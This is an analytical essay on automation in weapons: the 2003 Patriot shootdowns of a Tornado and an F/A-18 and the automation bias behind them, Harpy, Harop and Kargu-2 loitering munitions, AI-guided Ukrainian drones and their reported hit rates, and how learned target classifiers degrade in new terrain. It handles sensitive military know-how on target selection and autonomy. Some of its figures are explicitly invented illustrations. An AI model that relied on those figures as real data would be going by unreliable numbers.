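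The board does not say which mode the battery was in. It does say that the crew launched the missile and had time to decide, so a person apparently took the final step. If so, the Tornado was shot down because people accepted a wrong classification, which could have happened in semi-automatic mode too.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Units put their launchers on standby, which left the software in automatic mode but prevented it from firing. This contributed to the next loss, on 2 April.

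In Hawley's 2017 account, the system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, wanted the batteries to prepare and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired without a further command. Hawley says the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

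The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it. Near the predicted meeting point, it switched on its own seeker, found an F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and hit it. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004) and died instantly. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

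Other accounts, including Hawley's own 2007 report, say more simply that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, meaning that the software detected the jet but misidentified it. In the 2017 account, the software reported an object where there was none, and the jet happened to be nearby. This later account is more specific and explains why the seeker mattered, but the reports that could show which account is correct are classified.

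An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. His objection is persuasive for the order itself, since an officer cannot correct an effect he does not expect. It is weaker for the seconds after launch, when the director could see that a missile was in the air, though how much else he could see is not public.

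### Which quality failed

Ivor Caplin, a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado (Caplin (2004) listed the transponder among several). The causes of the two losses also differ in kind:

| Cause | What went wrong | Quality mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | A descending Tornado met criteria that covered missiles from all over the world | Predictability |
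| Identification signals | The Tornado's transponder failed, and the battery lacked the Mode 1 codes | Reliability |
| False track | Interference produced a ballistic missile that did not exist | Reliability |
| Isolated battery | The Tornado's attackers could not see the wider air picture | Predictability |
| Launcher status | The tactical director did not realise that "ready" would mean "fire" | Understandability |
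| Training and trust | Crews learned to trust the system and did not learn where it erred | Understandability |

The classification criteria are the hardest part of the case to categorize. Hawley treats misclassification as a reliability problem, which is reasonable if Patriot was designed to tell missiles from aircraft. But the software applied its criteria to ZG710 exactly as its programmers had written them, and would do the same to an identical track every time. The failure was in foreseeing which objects would meet the criteria. The British board said that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Bode and Watts write that the algorithm "was trained on a data set", which suggests machine learning, but in the passage they rely on, the criteria were "programmed into the Patriot computer".

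Investigators could explain the Tornado's loss in detail, including which of the software's conditions would not have been met if the aircraft's transponder had been working. Rule-based software makes this kind of explanation possible, but it came a year too late to help the Patriot crew, who had seen only a symbol on their display.

The South African Oerlikon accident was almost entirely a failure of reliability. In October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha, a twin-barrelled anti-aircraft gun swung out of its safe arc and fired along the line of neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. Early press reports speculated about a computer fault, but the South African defence ministry later blamed a broken pin in the gun's turning mechanism. On that explanation, the soldiers needed a sounder pin or a physical stop to keep the barrels from turning so far.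 A better classifier would not have saved them, because no sensor mistook them for a target.

### What the Army knew before the war

Hawley argues that the kind of losses that occurred in 2003 was predictable. In a 1992 paper, he had warned about the problems people have supervising automated air defence. Twelve years later he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and a specialist on the investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Operational tests before the war had also shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Developers kept promising technical fixes, and the crews' training and procedures did not include this information.

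The Army meanwhile used less experienced crews and trained them for less time, because it assumed that an automated system needs less skill. Hawley thinks it needs more, because an operator who works a system by hand practises all day, whereas a supervisor sits idle until something strange happens and then has to interpret it faster than the machine processes it. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre and asked Hawley's team to study the losses, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of rote drills.

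Hawley's team called the crews' behaviour automation bias, which psychologists have also measured in experiments. Hawley does not put most of the blame on the crews, who did what their instructors had taught them. *Machine Failing* (2024) presents a theory that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents, and the Patriot losses are one of its four supporting cases.

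This history complicates the claim that nobody can foresee the effects of rule-based weapons. The Army had evidence that Patriot would eventually mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, although no one could have predicted which aircraft or when. Knowing the type of error and its rough frequency would still help a commander decide whether to switch on the automatic mode, but the crews knew neither. Hawley is not a neutral witness, since the accidents vindicated his warnings, but the British board also found that training had neglected false alarms.

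Some of the remedies did address the crew's role. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly consent to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as the standby arrangement but avoids the problem the tactical director ran into. Training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches crews to question the system's classifications.

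The results were mixed. In a 2006 test of software that the Army had written partly to correct these faults, crews again fired at simulated friendly targets far too often. Hawley reported in 2017 that such errors still occurred, especially when a test did not follow its script. He also observed that the Army moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

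### The case for automatic air defence

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot much more favourably as a missile defence, calling its overall performance a "substantial success". Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting. The task force counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces.

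*Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports criticism from Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who pointed out that Iraq's ballistic missiles were slower and easier targets than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot did not cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The task force conceded that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but replied that their short range, and the need to hit them high up in case they carried chemical weapons, made the job harder. Both points seem fair, but the nine interceptions are good evidence only about Patriot's performance against fairly slow missiles.

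The error rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Two of the 11 engagements by US batteries (18%) hit friendly aircraft, a rate the Army considered unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. Since about 60 batteries were monitoring the airspace, the task force estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. If there were two million, two losses amount to one error per million sightings.

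Real targets were rare, as on the second road in the mine example. There were nine enemy ballistic missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties per missile. At that ratio, for 99% of its engagements to hit enemy missiles, Patriot could have shot down only one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 sorties. No exercise of realistic size could have verified a rate that low.

The figure of one in 20,500 is uncertain because it rests on only two losses. If such a campaign produced two losses on average, chance alone would give no losses about 14% of the time and four or more about equally often. The figure also understates the risk when Patriot was free to fire, because it includes many sorties flown after that freedom ended. The 41,000 sorties cover 30 days, but the US Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, after the second loss, about two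 weeks into the war.

The new rule required crews to request permission to fire, which often takes longer than the time available to decide when a ballistic missile is incoming. Hawley therefore thinks the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to launch. Hawley accepts that a large salvo requires a high degree of automation, because operators who checked each target would be overwhelmed. He objects to using the same mode when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

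This defence of automation is strong for ballistic missiles and much weaker for the Tornado. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq, and most of the measures that could have saved ZG710 would not have slowed interceptions because they would have been taken beforehand. Someone could have loaded the Mode 1 codes, written criteria for the missiles Iraq actually had, or routed returning aircraft around the batteries. The British recommendations included an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board asked for safe return corridors and a proper repair of Mode 4, which it had seen perform poorly in many exercises. It also wanted operators to have more control, which might delay interceptions by some seconds.

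Experience with other air-defence systems suggests that preparation helps. At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, a speaker described C-RAM, a gun system that protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and calculates the zones where the gun may fire. A commander activates the system for limited periods and can switch it off during an attack. The speaker knew of no incident of collateral damage in the previous 11 years, although C-RAM covers a much smaller volume of air than Patriot does. Another speaker said that Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts almost 90% of its targets, had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats.

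### Other air-defence incidents

Bode and Watts examined automated and autonomous features in 28 air-defence systems and studied human-machine interaction in four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision. The few tasks left to operators are extremely difficult, because they must spot rare errors in a process they do not carry out themselves. Bode and Watts argue that this limited role has quietly become the accepted standard for human control, while diplomats in Geneva debate what the standard should be.

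Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control over a specific attack. Operators need to understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions. Good training would help operators understand the system's weaknesses, and good communications would help them understand the situation, but neither guarantees enough time to scrutinise the machine's choice. Bode and Watts accept that even excellent training has limits.

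Their cases also include too little trust in machines. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board after the ship's crew disregarded correct information from its instruments about whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. An instruction to be more sceptical would have helped the Patriot crews but not the Vincennes crew, who needed to believe their instruments.

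There is less evidence about the other two cases. In 2014 a Russian-made Buk system destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, apparently using a launch vehicle operating without its usual command vehicle and main radar. In 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. Iran said the crew mistook it for a cruise missile, could not reach their superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. Nobody has publicly established how automated either system's operation was at the time. There is good evidence that isolation from the wider air picture was a factor in both cases, as it was with the Tornado, but not that loss of control to automation was.

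Bode and Watts chose cases that ended in disaster, so their cases do not include the months in which operators correctly overruled a label. The cases can show how supervision fails, but not how often it fails or whether crews working by hand would have made fewer mistakes.

A more recent incident shows that they might not have. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook returning aircraft for anti-ship missiles. Both aviators ejected and survived. In an investigation published a year later, the Navy concluded that the captain was wrong to fire, and blamed poor situational awareness in the ship's combat centre and too little training with the rest of the carrier group. The Gettysburg's Aegis combat system has automatic modes, but according to the Navy a person gave the order. Automation played a part insofar as computers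 assembled the tracks and identification data that the crew misread, as they do on any modern warship.

Hawley wrote in *Controlling armed robots* that the Army was slowly backing away from Patriot's fully automatic mode. The Gettysburg case suggests that this change will prevent some mistaken launches but not others. Requiring someone to consent to each shot would have prevented the launch that killed Nathan White, because nobody had meant to fire. It would not have saved the Tornado if, as the British summary implies, the crew did consent to that launch.

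## Loitering munitions before and after machine learning

A Patriot battery stays in one place and engages whatever comes within range, while a loitering munition searches an area its user has chosen and destroys itself in the attack. Some loitering munitions select targets using rules that people wrote, and some newer ones use trained neural networks. The aircraft and how soldiers use it can stay much the same when the selection method changes, which makes it easier to see what machine learning adds.

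### How the Harpy finds a radar

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. These are hard to hit because their crews can move them. If a strike arrives two hours after a reconnaissance aircraft locates a truck-mounted radar, a truck moving at 30 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 60 kilometres, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. A missile aimed at the old position would probably miss. The Harpy can be launched without knowing the radar's current position because it searches for the radar in flight.

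*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how the Harpy works. Before launch, the user programs a route, an area to search and the radar frequencies that count as targets. The Harpy flies to the area and searches for matching signals. If it detects one, it homes in on the source and dives. If the crew switches the radar off in time, the Harpy can break off the attack and resume circling. IAI advertises an endurance of nine hours.

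The real signal library is secret, so the entry described here is invented. A receiver can measure the frequency of a radar's pulses and how many arrive each second. The entry covers frequencies from 2.9 to 3.1 gigahertz and rates of 250 to 300 pulses per second. A radar transmitting 280 pulses per second at 3.0 gigahertz would match, but one transmitting 900 pulses per second at the same frequency would not. Anyone who has the library can check why a signal matched, as with any hand-written rule.

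As with the anti-radar munition described earlier, the user knows what kind of signal the Harpy will seek, but not which radar it will find or when. The enemy crew has more influence on the timing, because the Harpy can only find a radar that is switched on. Its receiver detects nothing about a radar's surroundings, so it cannot distinguish a radar beside a hospital from one in a forest. Civilian air-traffic and ship radars share parts of the radio spectrum with military ones, so a carelessly broad signal description could match them too.

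IAI has sold versions of the Harpy to China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Analysts often cite the Harpy as the clearest example of an autonomous weapon, but Bode and Watts note it is unclear whether anyone has fielded it in an autonomous mode. In the early 2000s IAI developed a datalink that lets an operator designate targets remotely.

### Cameras with an operator

IAI's next loitering munition, the Harop, was less autonomous than the Harpy. The company unveiled it in 2009 with a camera that sends video to an operator. In the mode IAI advertises, the operator picks a target on the screen, the Harop tracks it and dives, and the operator can call off the dive. The operator still doesn't know at launch what the Harop will hit, but knows by the time it dives.

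The operator was probably brought back partly because pictures are harder to classify than radar pulses. A signal can identify a type of radar almost by itself, but a vehicle looks different from every angle and may be half hidden by trees. Bode and Watts report that most target-recognition software could reliably detect only large, distinct objects such as tanks and radar installations.

Bode and Watts also catalogued 24 loitering munitions from around the world. All appeared to have some automated navigation, and the makers advertised most as needing an operator's approval to attack. At least eight seemed to have software for recognising targets or other objects, but Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. Much of this information comes from advertising, which is weak evidence of what a weapon can do and weaker evidence of how soldiers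 use it. Some makers say that removing the operator would require little new technology. Officials at AeroVironment, an American company, said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission with its Switchblade munition "pretty much exists today".

### Selection by a learned model

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains how learned target recognition works on a drone. The software scans the camera image for objects of interest, classifies them, and tracks each one from frame to frame. In a typical design, a neural network gives each object a label and a score.

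A munition that attacks by itself also needs a human-written rule for which labels to attack. Suppose the rule is "attack any truck that scores above 0.8". The developers chose the word "truck" and the number 0.8, but training determined which images score above 0.8, and these may include images of a tractor pulling a covered trailer.

The network often has to classify a target from few pixels. Bondar reports that Ukrainian developers have extended recognition from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. In a hypothetical camera with a picture 1,280 pixels wide and a 20-degree field of view, a six-metre truck would be about 73 pixels wide at 300 metres, 22 at one kilometre and 11 at two kilometres. Locking on from further away helps the drone avoid jamming near the target, but gives the network less detail for classifying it.

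One Ukrainian company, ZIR System, sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that fits on many types of strike drone. The module's model, trained on open-source data, has labels for tanks, artillery, trucks, infantry, minivans and civilian cars, among others. A label for civilian cars could help a drone avoid them or attack them, depending on the rule someone writes for that label.

Ukrainian engineers retrain such models often because the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage, and a learned model can fail on images unlike those it was trained on. But retraining makes it harder for soldiers to learn from experience. Correcting one entry in a Harpy's library leaves the other entries unchanged, whereas retraining a network can change its scores for every kind of object. A soldier who has learned over months what the old version mistook for a truck may be wrong about the new one.

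### Following a target and finding one

Many drones that people call autonomous only follow a target that a pilot has chosen. VGI-9, a guidance system that manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used, works this way. The pilot flies a small drone by video to the target area, identifies a target and locks onto it. The software then steers the drone into the selected point, even if jamming cuts the radio link. If the link holds, the pilot can still make small corrections.

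The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, sells a module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, one algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The Kyiv Independent compares this kind of target lock to the focus tracking on a decent digital camera.

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon covers a drone that searches an area and attacks whatever its software labels a target, but not one that attacks a target a person has chosen, even if a neural network does the tracking.

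Even after lock-on, a drone pilot who has chosen what to strike cannot be sure where the strike will happen. A drone that locks on from one kilometre away and flies at 120 kilometres per hour reaches a parked truck in 30 seconds. If the truck is driving away at 60 kilometres per hour, the drone takes a minute to catch it and strikes a kilometre further down the road, perhaps in a village. An artillery crew has the opposite problem, because it cannot be sure who will be at the place it chose. The drone's tracker can also slip from one vehicle to another when they pass close together. If the link is down, nobody can correct the error, and the drone may hit something that no one chose.

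The same equipment can sometimes be used with or without a pilot approving each target. ZIR's module detects targets automatically and could present them to a pilot for approval. The company is also working towards drones that fly out, find targets and attack them on their own, and CSIS reports that users can already upload a mission to search a zone without a radio link. Someone examining the wreckage might find it hard to tell whether a pilot had approved the target.

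### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, a panel of experts reporting to the United Nations Security Council described an attack in Libya a year earlier, in which forces of the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli pursued General Khalifa Haftar's troops. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage, in which the panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

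The passage, a single paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages, does not establish that this was the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people, though news reports presented it that way. The word "or" leaves open which weapons hit the convoys. Lock-on could also explain how the weapon worked without a data connection, since VGI-9 does not need one after the pilot has chosen a target. Only the word "find" implies that the weapon searched for its own targets, and the passage gives no evidence that it did.

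A later paragraph of the report says that Haftar's troops suffered significant casualties while drones and autonomous weapons harassed them. According to an article from The Verge in the ICRC's casebook, the report does not say outright that the autonomous weapons killed anyone. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, likewise calls the incident a "possible use".

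The Kargu-2 is a seven-kilogram quadcopter with a range of ten kilometres and an endurance of 30 minutes. It also has a manual mode. Its Turkish maker, STM, had advertised machine learning and real-time image processing for attacks on fixed and moving targets. After the UN report appeared, STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said that the company's autonomous technology was "mostly used for navigation purposes", which was not a full denial. STM had a commercial reason to advertise the attack capabilities and a diplomatic reason to emphasise navigation after the report. The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, because software could use machine learning to follow a vehicle that an operator had picked.

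The published material does not show whether a learned model selected anyone as a target in Libya, and nobody can tell without flight logs or the drones' settings. Autonomous use is hard to verify from outside because a Kargu-2 strike in manual mode may leave much the same debris as one in autonomous mode.

### Ukraine and Russia

The public evidence on AI in the war in Ukraine is much better, though most of it concerns lock-on. Bode and Watts quoted an earlier claim that no lethal weapon in active service used machine learning. Even if that was true at the time, it no longer is. CSIS reports that The Fourth Law's modules are in serial production and in use at the front. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex describes hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and says he could not have done it without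 AI guidance.

The scale is less certain. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when its industry built nearly two million drones in total. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5%. That would mean about a million AI-guided drones, but the estimate was of what the military wanted, not of deliveries.

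Claims of autonomy in this war need careful reading, because Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon and its forces often use "autonomous" to mean "unmanned". In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones instead of infantry, but people operated them remotely. The long-range Lyutyi drone flies parts of its route by itself, but operators mostly steer the final approach. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar says that "killer robots" have not yet reached the battlefield there.

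Other reporting suggests the boundary is moving. The New York Times, as summarised in Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, found that both sides were fielding drones that could increasingly fly, hunt and strike with little human control. It describes the Bumblebee, from a venture backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, as one of the most advanced. But the capability it reports is again lock-on, since an operator can point the Bumblebee at a target, lose contact and still hit it.

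Less is public about Russian systems. In 2022, Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, judged that Russia had probably not used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research organisation, later wrote that both sides were adding machine learning to new drones for limited tasks such as terminal guidance and image recognition. For the Lancet-3, the references to AI do not establish whether the munition selects targets or only follows them. In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) warned that such developments could erode the limits on autonomous weapons, but this warning concerns the trend and does not show that any particular drone finds its own targets.

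| System | Last choice a person makes | Autonomous in the ICRC's sense? | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | The search area and the radar signals | Yes | Several countries bought it, but autonomous use is unconfirmed |
| Harop, in the mode IAI advertises | A target on the video | No | Outsiders cannot verify which mode crews use |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Unknown | Only if the UN panel was right about "find" | A UN report and a partial denial by the maker |
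| VGI-9 and The Fourth Law's module | A target on the video | No | Interviews with makers and soldiers describe use at the front |
| ZIR's module on a search mission | The zone to search | Yes | The maker's goal, with no confirmed strike |
| Lancet-3 | Unknown | Unknown | Reports mention AI but do not establish its role |

### What the hit rates measure

According to CSIS, AI guidance raises the share of successful drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures are based on what several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies told CSIS, not on a trial that counted launches with and without the guidance.

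Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, gave the Kyiv Independent a similar figure. He said preliminary results from one brigade using his products showed an increase from 20% to 80%. Azhnyuk sells these products, and CSIS also interviewed his company, so the two figures may not be independent.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting point. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, but highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50%. An unnamed Ukrainian official also put the rate for manually controlled drones at 30 to 50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A rise from 15% to 75% is fivefold, while a rise from 40% to 75% is less than twofold. If the best pilots received the new modules first, their skill may also explain part of the gain.

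It is also unclear what counts as an attempt. Suppose that of 100 drones launched, 40 crash or find nothing before the pilot can lock on, and 45 of the other 60 hit. The success rate is 75% of locks but only 45% of launches. A maker could truthfully advertise 75%, but a commander deciding how many drones to send needs the 45% figure. CSIS also reports that a strike now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. If every launch has the same chance of success, those figures fit rates of about 75% and 12%, which suggests the interviewees were counting launches. But the success rates and the drones needed per strike come from the same interviews, so their agreement does not independently confirm them.

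Even if the figures are right, a higher hit rate does not necessarily make it easier to predict whether a drone will hit. At a 15% hit rate, someone who always predicted a miss would be right 85% of the time, while at a 75% hit rate, someone who always predicted a hit would be right only 75% of the time. The drone is more reliable, in that it more often does what the pilot intended, and the location of the explosion is also more predictable. A drone that loses its link may come down almost anywhere along its path, whereas one that completes its attack explodes close to the object on the pilot's screen. CSIS adds that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact part of a tank.

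Meanwhile, the process has become harder to understand. A pilot steering by hand can often say why a drone missed, for instance because the picture froze. If the tracker drifts off a truck, the pilot can see it happen but usually can't tell why. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, which is useful in a war but leaves little time to learn where the software fails. The US Army similarly gave Patriot crews less training because it assumed automation required less skill.

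These reports therefore give moderate support to the idea that AI can make the outcome more predictable while making the process harder to understand, but only for following a target that a person has already chosen. A drone that finds its own targets could hit something on every flight and still attack the wrong trucks, so evaluating it would require data on what it hit as well as how often. CSIS itself warns that modern AI's black-box nature makes outcomes unpredictable in combat, and calls full autonomy high risk unless operators can understand the system's decisions.

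### Bode and Watts's argument and the replies to it

Bode and Watts argue that loitering munitions have already weakened human control, although most still have an operator. Because the munitions carry sensors, travel far and can wait for a long time, it is less certain when, where and against whom soldiers will use force. Launching them from other aircraft extends the area they can reach. Some makers also design them for cities, where the scene changes constantly and sensors capture only part of it.

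Bode and Watts add that the operator's role can become nominal. WB Group, the Polish maker of the Warmate, claims that one person can control ten of its munitions at once in a coordinated attack. An operator who divided attention equally would have six seconds per minute for each. As with air defence, Bode and Watts worry that such practice is quietly setting the standard for human control.

They recommend a treaty that would require direct human assessment of each target, limit the duration and area of use, and keep machine learning out of targeting functions.

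*Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, supports part of this argument. It explains that older autonomous weapons were easier to control because users knew roughly where the weapons would apply force, were in the same place as the weapons, and could understand their simple target profiles. The Harpy meets only the last of these conditions, and an autonomous drone with a learned classifier may meet none of them.

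Loitering can, however, give soldiers time to look. Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel, in a study that Bode and Watts quote, suggest that this may help soldiers distinguish combatants from civilians better than they could with mortars, rockets or small missiles. Bode and Watts answer that loitering munitions involve more generalised targeting decisions and leave the location of the strike uncertain. Their answer holds for the Harpy but is less convincing for the Harop, whose operator may watch a street for several minutes before attacking, while a mortar crew often cannot see the street.

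The argument also relies heavily on what the user doesn't know at launch. If a person examines the target just before the strike, much of that uncertainty is gone by then. Bode and Watts could respond that a hurried approval on a small screen resolves little of it, and the example of the ten Warmates shows why. But that problem comes from the operator's workload, which an army could reduce by assigning fewer munitions to each person.

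Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion than their recommendations might suggest. They acknowledge that open sources cannot show how crews operate these weapons, and write that control "appears" to have declined. Their catalogue is good evidence that many munitions could attack with less supervision than their makers advertise, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

The proposed ban on machine learning is also hard to apply to the lock-on modules used in Ukraine. Bode and Watts classify homing on a designated target as a mobility function, which the ban would not cover, but elsewhere they include tracking among the functions that need limits. If the ban did cover neural-network trackers, it would remove software that helps drones hit the targets their pilots chose.

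### What changes with the selector

Replacing a signal library with a learned classifier does not change how long a loitering munition can search, how large the search area is or how many civilians live there. These depend on the battery or fuel, the user's plan and the location. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* points out that flight time limits a loitering munition in a way that it does not limit a mine. A Kargu-2 can search for at most half an hour and a Harpy for nine hours, so the user of the newer Kargu-2 may have less to foresee even though its software is more opaque. A pilot who locks a neural-network tracker on to a truck 30 seconds before impact can foresee the result better than someone who launches a Harpy with a readable signal library.

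The new selector changes which objects a weapon can search for. Few civilians own anything that emits signals like an air-defence radar's, but many own trucks. Suppose an area contains four enemy radars and one civilian radar, along with 20 military trucks and 400 civilian vehicles. Suppose both selectors also have the same error rates as the mine in the earlier example, triggering on 95% of lawful targets and 2% of everything else. If the munition comes across objects at random, a strike by the radar seeker will hit a lawful target more than 99% of the time, and a strike by the truck seeker about 70% of the time. The learned model's error rates are no higher than the library's, but the outcome is less certain because machine learning has made it practical to search for objects that civilians also own.

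A commander could avoid much of this by having the software attack only tanks, provided it rarely mistakes a tractor for one. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* similarly recommends limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, and also limiting the time, place and number of attacks. The limit on the number of attacks is relevant even though each loitering munition attacks at most once, because an army can launch many.

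The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would require users to know what triggers an attack. A Harpy's user could learn this by reading its library of radar signatures, but the user of a learned classifier would have to rely on tests, and would need new ones each time engineers retrained it.

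## Machine-learned target recognition under test

Test results for a learned classifier are useful only if they hold where soldiers use the weapon. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested vehicle recognition under changed conditions, and most found large drops in performance.

### From training images to a threshold

The rocket classifier in the earlier example had three measurements and three weights. A network that recognises vehicles in camera or radar images has far more of both, but developers build it in much the same way. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how developers commonly split the labelled images at random into a training set and a test set. They use the first to adjust the weights and the second to check the finished network.

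Recognition usually has two stages. According to the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), detection locates possible targets in a large image and classification names them. Errors accumulate across the stages. If a network detects 90% of the tanks and correctly names 90% of those it detects, it recognises only 81% of all the tanks.

The developers also choose the score above which the weapon treats an object as a target. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. At a threshold of 0.8, the network labels 950 of the trucks and 20 of the civilian vehicles as targets, the same rates (95% and 2%) as the mine's sensor in the earlier example. Raising the threshold to 0.95 might reduce those numbers to 850 and 5. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) assumes that armed forces acting in good faith will choose cautious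 settings like this, accepting more missed targets in return for fewer mistaken attacks.

A random split, however, draws the training and test sets from the same places, seasons and cameras, so the test measures only how the network performs on more images of the same kind. A threshold of 0.8 that lets through 2% of civilian vehicles in the test set may let through a very different share under other conditions.

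### The strike share in new terrain

A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a system encounters in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. In a label shift, the mix of objects changes, but each kind looks the same as before. This happened to the mine when the front moved on and most of the traffic became civilian. In a covariate shift, the inputs themselves change, for example because the light is different. The correct label for the same input can also change. Colijn and Podar mention new military uniforms, after which the same picture of a soldier may need a different label.

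A label shift lowers *p*, the proportion of lawful targets among the objects that the sensor encounters. A covariate shift can also change the sensor's detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose an army moves a learned classifier from farmland to a rocky region where it has never been tested, and detection of lawful targets falls from 95% to 70% while false alarms on everything else rise from 2% to 20%. These figures are invented, like those for the mine.

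If half of 1,000 objects are lawful targets, the system now strikes 350 lawful targets and 100 other objects. If only one in a hundred of 10,000 objects is a lawful target, it strikes 70 lawful targets and 1,980 other objects.

| Share of strikes that hit a lawful target | Familiar terrain | New terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Half the objects are lawful targets | 98% | 78% |
| One object in a hundred is a lawful target | 32% | 3% |

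Most of the decline comes from the rise in false alarms. The 32% would have dropped to 26% if only detection had fallen, but to 5% if only false alarms had risen. A test that measured only how many targets the classifier found would therefore miss most of the decline. In familiar terrain, most strikes would hit the wrong objects only if other objects outnumbered lawful targets by more than 47.5 to one. In the new terrain, that threshold falls to 3.5 to one.

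Sensors with written rules also get worse in new terrain. A rule that accepts any hot patch between four and eight metres long may work well on a cool night but match sun-heated rocks in a desert at noon, so its error rates could rise as much as a network's. But an engineer who examines the mistaken strikes can see that the rocks met the temperature and length conditions, and can tell the commander not to use the weapon until the ground cools. With a network, she has the images, the scores and millions of weights, but no written condition to check.

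### What the tests found

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at an angle. It was then given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90%. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

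These are round numbers from an official's remarks, and no published data support them. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from the test which change made the results worse.

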